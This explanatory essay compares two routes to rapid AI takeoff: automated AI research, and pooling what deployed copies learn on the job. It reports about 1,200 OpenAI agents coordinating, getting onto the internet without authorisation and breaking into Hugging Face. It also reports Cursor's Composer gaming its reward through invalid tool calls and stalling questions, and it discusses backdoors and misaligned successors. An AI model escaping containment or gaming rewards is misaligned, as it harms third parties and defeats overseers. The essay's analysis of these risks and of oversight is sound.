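# AI takeoff through learning in deployment compared with takeoff through automated AI research

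## Two accounts of how AI could improve very quickly

An AI takeoff is a period in which AI capabilities rise much faster than before, up to and past human level. Two processes could produce one. In the research loop, AI systems take over the research that yields better AI, and each new system does that research better than the last. In the deployment loop, AI systems gather experience in ordinary jobs, and the company behind them trains a shared model on that experience and puts the improved model back to work. The two loops can run at once and strengthen each other. Improvement happens in a different place in each loop, so different people would be in a position to notice it.

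### Weights, training and copies

Suppose a company sells an AI bookkeeper that a thousand firms use. The product runs on one language model, which consists of billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to any input. During training, a program has the model predict text or attempt tasks, scores the results, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the score. At some point the company stops training, saves the weights (a saved version is called a checkpoint), tests them and releases the model. Customers then use the model, and this stage is called deployment. Each firm runs at least one instance of the model, called a copy, and all the copies use the same weights.

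One copy spends a morning on a bakery's books and posts the flour supplier's invoices to a single account. The owner objects that half of each invoice belongs to the café next door, and the copy splits them correctly for the rest of the session. It does better only because the owner's correction is now in its context window, the text from which the model works out each next word. The model's weights have not changed. That text is lost when the session ends, so the next session starts from the released weights and posts the invoices wrongly again. The other 999 firms never benefit from the correction.

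Many products partly work around this by saving notes and loading them in the next session. Keeping the lesson in the model itself would require continual learning, which is learning that continues after release and lasts beyond a single session.

### The research loop

The older of the two accounts goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) expected an "explosion" once people used a good enough machine to design a better one. Good (1965) made the argument more fully in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defining an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and the "intelligence explosion" that followed would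 leave human intelligence far behind. Good added that this would go well only if the machine was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

Good did not show that each machine would improve on its designer by enough to sustain the series. If each round brought a smaller gain than the last, progress could flatten out. His argument also has a demanding starting point, since the first machine must already beat people at everything.

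*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) requires less of AI systems, which only have to be good at AI research for the process to start. The paper was published in September and has 22 authors, including staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. It describes a feedback loop in which AI systems become better and faster at AI research, which enlarges the effective research workforce, and that workforce then produces better AI systems, which enlarge it again. The paper concentrates on software, meaning better algorithms, data, code and training methods, because an improved system can be used in research almost at once, while better chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

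They estimate the possible workforce by dividing a company's daily output of text by the amount one AI researcher would produce in a day. OpenAI alone has the computing power to generate on the order of 10 trillion tokens a day (a token is a fragment of text about the length of a short word). On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a human working day. That comes to 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million after allowing for a tenfold error either way, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ. The figure assumes that the systems match human experts, cost no more to run than today's, and use all of the company's capacity, leaving none for customers. The number of researchers is also a poor guide to output, since millions of them would duplicate one another's work and wait for the same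 chips.

Feedback of this kind is not new, since better chips already power better tools for designing chips. Chan and colleagues argue that AI research may differ in how much of the work machines would do. As they replace people on more tasks, each software advance speeds up a larger share of the work that leads to the next. Several frictions slow this loop. Ideas get harder to find, experiments need computing power, training needs data, some tasks may resist automation, and some steps take time, such as training runs of three months or more. Whether the growing workforce outpaces the rising difficulty of ideas depends on a quantity called the returns to research effort. Slow steps lengthen the generation time, the time one trip round the loop takes. Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, and conclude that an explosion is possible.

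### The deployment loop

In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, described spending perhaps a hundred hours building small tools that used language models to tidy transcripts and pick out clips. The models were middling at these jobs and did not improve. When Patel co-wrote an essay with one, its suggestions were poor for the first few paragraphs, improved once it had seen Patel's rewrites, and were poor again in the next session. Patel argued that human workers are valuable mostly because they build up context, examine their failures and pick up small efficiencies with practice. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later agreed that models' inability to learn this way is a major obstacle, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*.

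Patel's best-known argument explains why saved notes may not be enough. A child learns the saxophone by blowing into it, listening and adjusting. Patel imagines instead that each student gets one attempt and has to leave at the first mistake, while the teacher writes up what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without any practice. This won't work, however good the notes become. Patel returned to the image in August 2026, in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, this time with an endless queue of students who write the notes themselves, and again concluded that at some point the experience has to go into the brain. For a language model, the natural equivalent is the weights.

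The saxophone is about the most favourable example Patel could pick, because so little of the skill can be put into words. What the bookkeeper learned at the bakery fits in one sentence, so a notes file could record it. A feel for which odd-looking payments deserve a phone call would be harder to write down. Patel also gives an example closer to office work. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, compresses long sessions into summaries, and it would often undo a hard-won optimisation because the summary had left out the reason for it. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who replied to the essay, agreed that learning on the job matters but thought the gap between people and models was one of degree. In his view, people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, and reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earned a good score, could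 do much the same. Models are worse than people at judging their own work and at sample efficiency, which is how little experience a learner needs to acquire a skill, but Greenblatt saw both improving.

So far this is an argument that AI needs to learn at work. It becomes an account of takeoff if the copies also pool what they learn in a single model, which no human workforce can do. The copy at the bakery learns about split invoices, one at a shipping firm learns about customs duties, another at a hospital learns about grant accounting, and the model ends up with all of it. If this extended from bookkeeping to the rest of the economy, one AI would in effect be learning every job at the same time. Patel thought such a system might quickly become a superintelligence without any further progress in algorithms, and called the result a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion".

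The word "further" matters there because somebody first has to invent a workable way for AI to learn on the job. In June 2025, Patel gave even odds that AI would match people at learning on the job across white-collar work by 2032. Greenblatt added that even then, AI might improve slowly if each lesson takes a lot of computing.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's models, had already made the point about sharing. In the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*, from May 2023, he compared digital copies to 10,000 people who all know something as soon as one of them learns it. The abstract of a talk he gave later that year, *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* (Hinton, 2023), explains that identical digital agents can study thousands of different datasets and then average the changes to their weights.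 People can't share knowledge this way, and a pupil can only try to imitate the teacher, which is slow. Hinton offered this difference as the reason chatbots of the time could learn so much more than any one person. It is good evidence that sharing works, at least among copies that start out identical and learn from prepared data, but it doesn't show whether a copy can draw the right lesson from messy experience, such as a morning's work at a bakery.

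In practice the copies might not stay identical. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) relays an idea from the AI researcher Beren Millidge in which agents, models that carry out work over many steps, do jobs and then bring what they have learned back to a "hive mind" model. The central model absorbs it in batches by distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of others. Each agent could be a specialist, with a general reasoning core plus whatever its job requires. By August 2026 Patel was asking what would follow if the base model changed every day based on millions of sessions.

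A firm could instead keep its lessons in a fork, a version of the weights changed for that firm alone, but this would be expensive for small customers. Chips run a set of weights efficiently only when they process many streams of text at once, more than 2,400 for DeepSeek V3 by Patel's rough calculation. A lone user's private weights might run a hundred times less efficiently. This problem arises only if the learning requires changes throughout the weights, since a small add-on would be cheaper. A large bank could use its own fork enough to run it efficiently, but the bakery could not and would probably depend on the pool.

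### Where the loops meet

The research loop could supply the flexible on-the-job learning that the deployment loop lacks. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, replied to Patel's June essay that automated research would bring such learning much sooner, with even odds by the end of 2028. In the scenario it arrives gradually. The company adds a training run on recent experience every week, then every day, with a growing share of the data coming from real work, until a more elegant method replaces these repeated runs. Deployment could also help research. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, doubts that research inside a data centre could produce broad superintelligence without experience from outside.

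The two loops overlap when a company uses copies of its model as researchers and trains the next model on their sessions. Those copies are deployed too, so the company is automating research and learning from deployment at the same time, even without outside customers.

### How each loop could lead to catastrophe

Rapid improvement is dangerous where defences move more slowly than threats. Chan and colleagues give the example that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, ship and administer every dose of vaccine. A research loop could also be well advanced before outsiders heard of it, because companies use the relevant systems internally first. The deployment loop should give more notice, and Patel expects customers to see broken early versions of continual learning long before a good one. But it could shorten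 the time between an ability first appearing and being widely used. If one copy of the bookkeeper learned something new, a thousand firms might be using it the next day.

Loss of control would happen differently in the two accounts. With automated research, people would have fewer chances to catch mistakes as they do less of the work, and they would lose the expertise to do so. A misaligned system, one with goals its developers did not intend, could then corrupt the training of its successors. Chan and colleagues illustrate the related danger of escape with an incident in which OpenAI set roughly 1,200 agents to work on isolated cybersecurity tests. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident is evidence about containment rather than an example of a model tampering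 with its successor.

In the deployment loop, the risk begins with training material that nobody chose for safety. *Implications of continual learning for LLM agents* (2026) points out that a developer can select the tasks a model trains on before release, but a strong continual learner would do most of its learning afterwards. If clients praise the bookkeeper for tidy accounts, a copy might learn to hide discrepancies, and pooling would then spread the habit to every other firm. The same essay series describes agents that revise their goals on reflection and values that spread between copies through shared memory or weights. Patel worries that users could plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, in the shared model. Most of this is forecast, since today's models are still weak continual learners.

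Either loop could also concentrate power. Chan and colleagues fear that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, or that a few people with privileged access to the best systems could overwhelm the institutions meant to restrain them. With the deployment loop, the best model attracts more work, and that work makes it better. Customers also become reluctant to switch supplier, because they would lose an assistant with months of context and have to train a new one from scratch. In December 2025 Patel expected no runaway leader, arguing that rivals would soon copy any method and that earlier data flywheels, in which use produces data that improves the model and attracts more use, had done little to reduce competition. By August 2026 Patel was predicting accelerating returns to being ahead. The two positions are partly compatible, because a rival that copies the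 method still lacks the leader's accumulated experience.

### Telling the loops apart

A better way to distinguish the two loops than comparing benchmark scores, which both would raise, is to ask what would happen if the company stopped training on customers' sessions. Its progress would slow if it were in the deployment loop but would keep accelerating if it were in the research loop. The deployment loop should also produce the largest gains in the jobs where the company has the most copies of its AI at work.

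Some of the signs are visible from outside. If models improve through use in the field, companies have reason to release their best ones early. Patel notes that Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 but didn't release it to the public until June, which under continual learning would have meant losing four months of lessons from public use. Patel also expects discounts for customers who let the company train on their sessions. A lengthening gap between internal use and release would be weak evidence for the research loop. Companies have better evidence for that loop in their internal records. Chan and colleagues want them to report the share of research contributions that AI systems produce, how fast algorithmic efficiency improves, and how research spending is divided between people, experiments and running AI researchers. For the deployment loop, the corresponding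 records would cover how often the weights change after release and how much of the training data comes from customers' work.

The two loops also differ in where to check them. In the research loop, an important point is the decision to put a new model to work on research. Chan and colleagues suggest that independent evaluators test systems before then, or that auditors work inside the company. In the deployment loop, the natural place is the merge pipeline, which combines what separate copies have learned, just before the new weights go back to customers. A single test before release would cover only the first version of the bookkeeper. The machine-learning researcher Stephanie Chan similarly said in the keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) that many existing techniques for evaluating and aligning models assume one fixed base model. Patel proposes monthly or quarterly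 inspections instead of a single test. If the weights change every day, a quarterly inspection would examine about one version in ninety.

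## Tracing how experience from many copies reaches one model

When the bakery's owner corrects the AI bookkeeper about the flour invoices, the correction could reach the other 999 firms by several routes. The company could include the session in the training data for its next release, or turn the owner's reaction into a score and use reinforcement learning to train the model to score higher. It could store the lesson in a version of the weights that only the bakery uses, and later combine that version with those of other firms. It could also leave the weights unchanged and have the copy write the lesson in a file that other copies read. The routes differ in how quickly a lesson spreads and whether anyone can inspect or remove it.

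### Training the next release on session logs

The slowest route is also the closest to how companies already build models. The product logs each session, including the owner's requests, the model's replies, the files it opened and the entries it posted. After some weeks, the company removes the sessions it has no permission to use, strips out personal details and picks the sessions that went well. For programming work, it can check whether the code passed its tests. For bookkeeping, the evidence is weaker, perhaps that the owner accepted the entries or that another model graded them highly. The company then fine-tunes the model on the chosen sessions, which means continuing its training on a small, specific set of examples. Here the training adjusts the weights to make each next word in the log more likely.

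What the model learns depends heavily on which data the company selects. The bakery's session contains both the wrong entry and the corrected one, so training on the whole log would also train the model to make the mistake. An engineer would have to exclude the first attempt. Selecting only successful sessions leaves out every job that the copies failed at, unless a person or a stronger model writes the correct answer.

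*Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* imagines a monthly version of this, in which Anthropic would add successful Claude Code sessions to the fine-tuning data for each new model. The essay predicts that this would produce very powerful coding agents but still calls it a bandaid. It distinguishes a world model, which is general knowledge of how things work, from a world state, which is what is happening now. A language model holds the world state only in the working memory of its current session. Monthly training could teach the bookkeeper that bakeries often share deliveries with a café, but it wouldn't keep track of the credit note this bakery is waiting for. This is a good objection to the idea that monthly training could replace a particular employee. It is a weaker objection to the deployment loop as an account of takeoff, because takeoff needs general skill to build up in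 the shared model, and a notes file could keep track of the credit note.

While the lesson is still in a log, anyone at the company with access can read it. After training, nobody can look it up, because it is spread over many of the model's weights, which also serve other purposes. The company can undo the whole update by going back to the previous checkpoint. To remove only the bakery's lesson, it would have to retrain from that checkpoint on all the other sessions, which is possible only if it has kept their logs.

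### Reinforcement learning from live users

Fine-tuning on selected logs has the model imitate good sessions. Reinforcement learning can use the bad ones too, because it works from a score. If the owner keeps an entry, the company might count that as +1, and if the owner reverses it, as −1. The basic method for turning such scores into changes in the weights is the policy gradient:

w ← w + η (R − b) ∇ log π(a | s; w)

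Here w stands for the weights, s for the situation (the text in front of the model) and a for the model's action. π(a | s; w) is the probability that a model with these weights takes action a in situation s, and ∇ log π is the direction in which to move the weights to make action a more likely. R is the reward, the baseline b is the reward the model usually gets in such situations, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. The update makes an action more likely if its reward was above the baseline and less likely if it was below. In practice, a program averages these updates over many sessions before changing the weights, because the reward in any one session depends heavily on luck.

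Suppose a single weight determines the chance that the bookkeeper splits an invoice, currently 20%, through a logistic function. One copy splits the flour invoice and the owner approves, so R − b is 1. Let η be 0.5. For a logistic function, the gradient is one minus the probability of the action, or 0.8. The weight therefore rises by 0.5 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the chance of splitting the next such invoice rises from 20% to about 27%. A real model spreads the change over billions of weights.

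The example also shows two limits of the method. It can reinforce splitting an invoice only if the bookkeeper sometimes does so by chance. It also loses most of the information in the owner's words, because the company reduces the explanation that half the flour belongs to the café to a score of −1, which shows only that something went wrong.

The formula assumes that the sessions come from the model in training. Sessions from last month's model show which of that model's habits worked, but the current model may have different habits, so companies want the loop to be short. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a loop at the coding company Cursor that can produce a new checkpoint about every five hours, including testing. The company needs to store the sessions and scores only until it has trained on them, and its engineers can read both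 during that time. They can easily go back to an earlier checkpoint, but with several updates a day, a bad habit might go unnoticed through dozens of updates, and going back would discard everything the model had learned since that checkpoint.

### Keeping a customer's lessons separate

A company can leave the shared model as it is and put the bakery's lessons in a fork. A full fork takes up as much storage as the original model, which may have hundreds of billions of weights. A low-rank adapter is a far smaller alternative. It freezes the weights W of a layer and adds a correction that is the product of two thin grids of numbers:

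W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it holds 16 million weights. With a rank of 8, B has 4,000 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,000 columns. The company then trains and stores 64,000 numbers, 0.4% as many as W holds, but the correction can change the layer's output in only eight independent directions.

Training an adapter on one firm's sessions can take minutes or hours. An adapter is also the easiest change to the weights to undo, since the company can switch it off and return the bakery to the released model. Nobody can tell what an adapter has learned by reading its numbers, but an inspector can compare how the model behaves with and without it. Because the training data came from one firm's books, the company has to guard the adapter about as carefully as the books.

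Full forks are expensive to run as well as to store. To produce each token, a chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory, which takes much longer than the arithmetic for a single stream of text. The chip can then apply those weights to many streams, so users of the same model can split the cost of the fetch. If one fetch cost 24 cents (a made-up figure), a fork's only user would pay 24 cents per token, while 2,400 users sharing a model would pay a hundredth of a cent each. Beyond some number of streams, the arithmetic takes longer than the fetching, and adding more streams no longer lowers the cost per token.

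In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel puts the efficient batch size for DeepSeek V3 at more than 2,400 streams. The batch is this large partly because the model is sparse, meaning it uses only some of its weights for each token. Different streams need different weights, so it takes many streams to keep all the weights in use. The penalty for a lone user, which Patel estimates at 100 times or more, could be well below 2,400 times because a single stream doesn't require the chip to fetch the whole model.

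If each of the thousand firms had its own modified copy of the full model, the chip could not use one fetch of weights from memory to serve several firms, and a firm with three sessions open would have a batch of three. With adapters, the chip can still run all the firms' streams through the shared weights together and add each firm's small correction separately.

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares two research designs from Google that differ in how much of the model they change during use. Titans attaches a separate memory network to the model and changes that network's weights slightly whenever the input is surprising. Hope lets almost all the weights change during a session, which makes it much harder to serve to many users at once. The essay predicts that companies will start with updates that can be computed offline and shared among many users. It also suggests that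 large firms might pay for a custom checkpoint trained on their code, documents and messages. Even an inefficient one could be worth the money, since a senior engineer costs $200,000 or more. These forecasts are still speculative, because they extrapolate from small systems, and the largest Titans model tested had 760 million weights.

By the same reasoning, an AI company is well placed to run a fork for its own research. Thousands of copies working on its experiments would produce enough experience to fill the training batches, and the company would not need any outside client to agree to the training. The fork could learn on the job as part of the research loop while customers still shared one fixed model.

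### Combining the forks

If each customer has a private version of the model, what the bakery's version learns stays in that version. For one model to learn every job, the AI company has to merge the versions, which Patel suspects is technically harder than updating one customer's weights.

The simplest way is to average them. Federated learning, a family of methods for training one model on data that stays on many separate devices, uses this rule:

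w = Σₖ (nₖ / n) wₖ

Here wₖ is the value of a weight in fork k, nₖ is the number of sessions that fork learned from, and n is the total number of sessions across all forks. A program applies the rule to each weight separately. Since the forks all started from the same released weights, averaging their weights gives the same result as averaging their changes and adding that average to the released weights.

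Suppose the bakery's fork has raised one weight by 0.4, which makes the model more likely to split invoices. A hardware shop's fork has lowered the same weight by 0.4, because its owner wants every invoice kept whole. If the two forks have been used equally, the merged change is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = 0. Both lessons are lost, and the merged model handles invoices exactly as the released one did. If the bakery accounts for 90% of the sessions, the merged change is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × (−0.4) = +0.32, and the model becomes more likely to split the hardware shop's invoices too.

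A lesson can also fade even if no other fork's changes conflict with it. Suppose one firm's fork, out of a thousand, gets an average amount of use and learns something about customs duties, while the other forks don't change the relevant weight. Averaging shrinks that fork's change from 0.4 to 0.0004. If the company added up the changes instead, rare lessons would keep their full strength, but a lesson that all thousand forks had learned would move the weight by 400.

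Hinton's observation that digital agents can share knowledge by averaging their changes applies best when they average often. If each fork takes one training step before the merge, the result is the same as taking one step on all the sessions pooled together. In that step, the updates from the bakery and the hardware shop still cancel out on the shared weight. But over many more such steps, training can make use of other weights that respond to a difference between the shops, such as the café next door. This can't happen when forks train alone for a month before a single merge.

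With averaging, the company has to keep each fork's weights but doesn't need to collect the sessions. Customers with confidential books may like that, but an inspector then has only numbers to read. Averaging is quick because it takes one weighted sum per weight, and testing the result would probably take longer. If one fork is bad, the company can recompute the average without it, provided it has kept the others. After another round, recomputing no longer fully removes the bad fork's influence, because every new fork has started from weights that include its share.

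Distillation combines the forks' behaviour instead of their weights. The company collects a large set of prompts, has each fork answer the ones in its specialty, and trains the shared model to give the same answers or to assign the same probabilities to each possible next token. The shared model can then keep two lessons that would cancel out if the company averaged the weights. For example, it can learn to split an invoice when the prompt mentions that a café shares the delivery, and to leave the hardware shop's invoice whole.

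Distillation transfers a lesson only if some prompt brings it out. For example, a fork may have learned which unusual payments warrant a phone call, but its answers to routine questions might never show this. Distillation also takes more computing, because the forks must generate answers and the shared model must train on them, so an update is more likely to take hours or days than minutes. An advantage is that people can read the answers before training starts, although a student model can pick up traits that its teacher's answers don't visibly express. To remove one fork's influence, the company would restore a checkpoint from before the distillation and distill again without that fork's answers.

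*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi et al., 2026) defines knowledge seeding, a form of distillation in which one or more small models teach a larger one. The larger student has room for what its teachers have learned, whereas distillation more often compresses a large model into a small one. In the paper's experiments, a model teaches an enlarged version of itself, so the results leave open whether a thousand forks that disagree could teach one model.

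### Catastrophic forgetting

Because the same weights serve many skills, a change that adds one skill can damage another. *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) describes this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, as learning new tasks at the expense of proficiency on old ones. Training on a month of bakery invoices changes the weights to suit invoices, and nothing in those sessions corrects the model if it gets worse at customs duties. Pooling gives some protection, since the training data also includes the shipping firm's sessions. But if no customer needs a skill that month, the data contains nothing to preserve it.

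One common remedy is replay, which mixes old examples in with the new ones. This means storing the old data and paying to train on it again. Another, elastic weight consolidation, estimates how much each weight matters to the old skills and adds a penalty for moving it:

penalty = (λ / 2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

In this formula, wᵢ* is the old value of weight i, Fᵢ is its estimated importance and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training can still change unimportant weights freely, but few of them may be left after many lessons. A developer can also freeze the old weights and add new ones for each lesson. An adapter does this for the first lesson, but Behrouz and colleagues point out that repeated updates often cause forgetting with adapters too.

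Their own method adds new weights repeatedly. Google Research's *The sleep framework*, an announcement from October 2026, presents it as a way for models to keep taking in new facts after release. The model contains a chain of memory blocks that change at different speeds, so that a fast block might update ten times for every update of the slower block after it. Each fast update can overwrite something useful. Before that happens, the model stops taking in new input, and a training program moves the knowledge into the slower block:

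1. The program computes the next update to the fast block but doesn't apply it yet.
2. It adds a small group of new weights, called an expert, to the slower block and freezes all the others.
3. It trains the new expert so that the model, with the fast block's update included, behaves as it did before the update. The expert learns from the old model's probabilities and from rewards for continuing a text as the old model would.
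4. It applies the update and clears out the experts that earlier rounds had added to the fast block, which frees up space.

This training does not change the older weights in the slower block. In a second phase, called dreaming, the model trains itself. It writes practice material about what it has recently learned, with some randomly chosen experts switched on to bring in unrelated knowledge. The program trains a separate instance on each promising piece of material and rewards the model if that instance improves.

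In one test, Behrouz and colleagues trained models on 200 passages of text and then asked 974 questions about them without showing the passages again. A model that had not seen the passages answered 31.9% correctly, and ordinary fine-tuning raised this only to 32.0%. SEAL, an earlier method in which a model writes its own training data, reached 43.2%. The best version of sleep reached 46.2%. Without dreaming it reached 36.2%, so most of the gain came from the practice material that dreaming adds.

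In another test of forgetting, models learned to translate from Manchu and Kalamang, two languages that were not in their original training. When models studied one language after the other, those that relied on the context window lost most of what they had gained. A model with three stages of consolidation did almost as well as when it had studied each language on its own. Models trained with ordinary fine-tuning forgot at least one of the languages.

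These results are encouraging but small in scale. The tests covered two languages and 200 passages, while deployment could involve millions of sessions, and the base models had 8 billion weights or fewer. The slowest block has no slower block to pass its experts to, so it has to keep growing or eventually fill the space its designers reserved. Sleep also consolidates the memories of a single model, so a company that used it in every copy would still have to merge what the copies had learned.

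### Sharing notes while the weights stay fixed

Written notes cannot cause this kind of forgetting, because they don't change the model's weights. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a commercial version for companies that run agents on Anthropic's service. The memories are files in a store that several agents can use at once without overwriting one another's work. Each agent has its own permissions, so an agent might be able to read the whole organisation's store but write only to one user's. A log records which agent and session each memory came from, and developers can restore an earlier version or delete material from the history.

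On this route, the lesson about the flour is a sentence that the bakery's accountant can read and correct, and another copy can use it as soon as it is in the store. In Anthropic's example, however, the widest store covers one organisation. All thousand firms could share a store, but the bakery's notes might contain its prices and the names of its suppliers, so somebody would have to remove those first. Otherwise, the notes would improve only the bakery's own copies.

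Keeping good notes is also a skill, because an agent has to decide what to record before it knows what it will need, as Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) points out. *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (杨, 2026), an account of that study for the Chinese site DoNews, gives results from the video game Pokémon Red. An older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, wrote 413 memory files in 10,000 steps and won one badge. Many of the files soon went out of date. Claude Fable 5 kept nine files, mostly strategies, plans and rules it had verified, and won four badges. The newer model was also better at many other things, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the notes.

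Out-of-date notes can be worse than none. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites a study in which an agent that only added to its notes scored 0.21 once the facts had changed, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31. If the café next door closes, a note to split the flour invoice will produce a wrong entry every week until someone removes it.

Anthropic's remedy is also called dreaming, but unlike Google's version it changes only the notes. *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes it as a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and memory stores, looks for patterns and tidies up the memories. In the Pokémon study, the model had written down the wrong location for a building and kept falling into the same trap. According to 杨, it compared the note with the session logs during dreaming, corrected it, and then got through that part of the game. This worked because the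 company had kept the logs; otherwise, the wrong note would have been the only record.

The size of the context window also limits pooling. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* equates a window of 128,000 tokens with a 300-page book. If each of the thousand firms added a page of lessons a day, the notes would fill more than three of these windows daily, and even a window of a million tokens would overflow on the third day. Each copy therefore has to search the store and load a few pages. It may miss a lesson because nothing in the current job prompts a search for it, whereas a lesson in the weights can affect every answer without a search.

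A company could combine the two by using notes for quick sharing and then training the next release on the best of them. That would carry the bakery's lesson to everyone, but it would also make the lesson harder to remove. Before the training run, someone could remove it by deleting the note and any others that copies had based on it. Afterwards the lesson would also be in the weights, so deleting the notes would no longer be enough.

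## Measuring what each loop contributes today

The coding company Cursor has published figures for a deployment loop that is already running. The most detailed figures for the research loop come from Anthropic. The two companies measure different things, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but each set gives a rough idea of how far that loop has progressed.

### Live training at Cursor

Tab, which suggests the next edit while a programmer types, was the first model Cursor trained on live use. Cursor reports that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day and that it takes 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a checkpoint and collect data for the next one. If traffic were even through the day, that would be 25 to 33 million requests per round. Short suggestions suit this kind of training because the programmer accepts or ignores each one within seconds.

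Composer, Cursor's agent, takes on longer jobs, such as reading through a project, changing its files and running commands. Its loop takes about five hours. Jackson and colleagues write that code in the user's editor records how people react to the current checkpoint, and that Cursor turns billions of tokens from these sessions into reward signals. Cursor then trains the model on these signals, runs the new version through its test suites and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The company uses real sessions because it can simulate a programmer's computer fairly well, but not how the programmer behaves.

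Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users at the same time. The share of edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency, the wait for a response, fell by 10.3%.

This is good evidence that live training made the product better, but much weaker evidence about takeoff, partly because Jackson and colleagues don't say how many checkpoints produced the gains. A 2.28% rise in the share of kept edits would be extraordinary from a single five-hour round. Over a hundred rounds, or about three weeks, it would average roughly 0.02% per round. The measures also have ceilings. Users can't keep more than 100% of edits, and an agent could approach that figure on easy requests without becoming able to do harder ones. A takeoff would require gains that continue round after round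 and extend to work the model couldn't do before.

Cursor made its next model mostly without live training. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company started from Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion weights, trained it further on code, and then used reinforcement learning on tasks in simulated Cursor sessions. Cursor reports a major improvement over earlier Composer models on CursorBench, its in-house test. Use of the product still influenced the model indirectly, since the training tasks reflect the most common requests and the CursorBench tasks come from sessions of Cursor's own engineers. But even at the company with the fastest public deployment loop, the large gain in ability seems to have come from training before release, and live training then refined the product.

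### How Composer gamed its reward

Live training twice taught Composer to avoid bad scores without doing better work. The first case involved tool calls, the commands by which an agent reads a file or runs a program. Cursor originally discarded every example with an invalid call. On a task that Composer was likely to fail, a valid attempt would usually receive a negative reward, while an invalid call received none. Composer began to make invalid calls on such tasks. Policy-gradient training can produce this behavior because each update makes the failed attempts less likely, and the invalid calls, which are left out of the updates, take up more of the remaining probability. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

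The second case was harder to spot because asking for clarification is often useful. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so a risky edit could lower its score. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, which the reward never penalised, however many it asked. Without intervention, the model would have edited less and less. Cursor's staff noticed the fall in edits through their monitoring and changed the reward.

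Jackson and colleagues argue that a model finds it harder to get away with such tricks in live training than in a simulation, because users want their work done and each trick ends up as a bug report. This is plausible for tricks that annoy users, such as refusing to write code, but less reassuring for faults that users can't see. In both of Cursor's cases, the company also had to fix the reward before the loop could continue improving the product. Fixing the reward is research work, so this kind of deployment loop can run only as well as the research behind it. If AI systems took over these fixes, the research loop would be speeding up the deployment loop.

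Composer's users currently respond within about an hour of a suggested edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work alone for longer, which would make feedback less frequent but clearer, because users would be judging a finished task.

### Do agents get better with practice?

Cursor pools small reactions from many people, but in Patel's version of the deployment loop, each copy has to learn something substantial from its own job before there is much to pool. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of learning in six domains: software engineering, radio monitoring, disease forecasting, sales forecasting, database queries and poker.

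Each test is a series of related problems with a hidden pattern that an agent can discover only by working through them. In the database test, an agent answers 40 questions about product reviews. The tables have obscure names, and some prices are in cents while others are in dollars. The agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher if it uses fewer. Halfway through, the tables' names and formats change, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

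A strong model might do well at all this without learning anything. Asawa and colleagues therefore run each system twice on every problem, once with its accumulated experience and once from a fresh start, and calculate

gain = (r_with − r_without) / (r_max − r_without)

where r is the average reward and r_max is the highest reward possible. If a system scores 0.40 from a fresh start and 0.55 with experience, and the maximum is 1, its gain is 0.15 / 0.60, or 25%. It has captured a quarter of the improvement available to it. That is about what the best system managed:

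| How the system keeps its experience | Model | Gain | Average cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the context window | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code, which summarises long histories | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Mem0, which retrieves stored memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Whole history in the context window | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| ACE, which maintains a playbook | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
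| Notepad that the model edits itself | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |

With GPT-5.4, the best of the dedicated memory systems only matched the simple method of keeping everything, and the most expensive did much worse. Results also differed widely between jobs, which the averages don't show. Claude Code gained 65.1% in sales forecasting, while the top-ranked system learned almost nothing about poker, the codebase or the disease studies, where chance correlations appeared to mislead it. Agents also tended to stick with early mistakes after feedback had revealed them.

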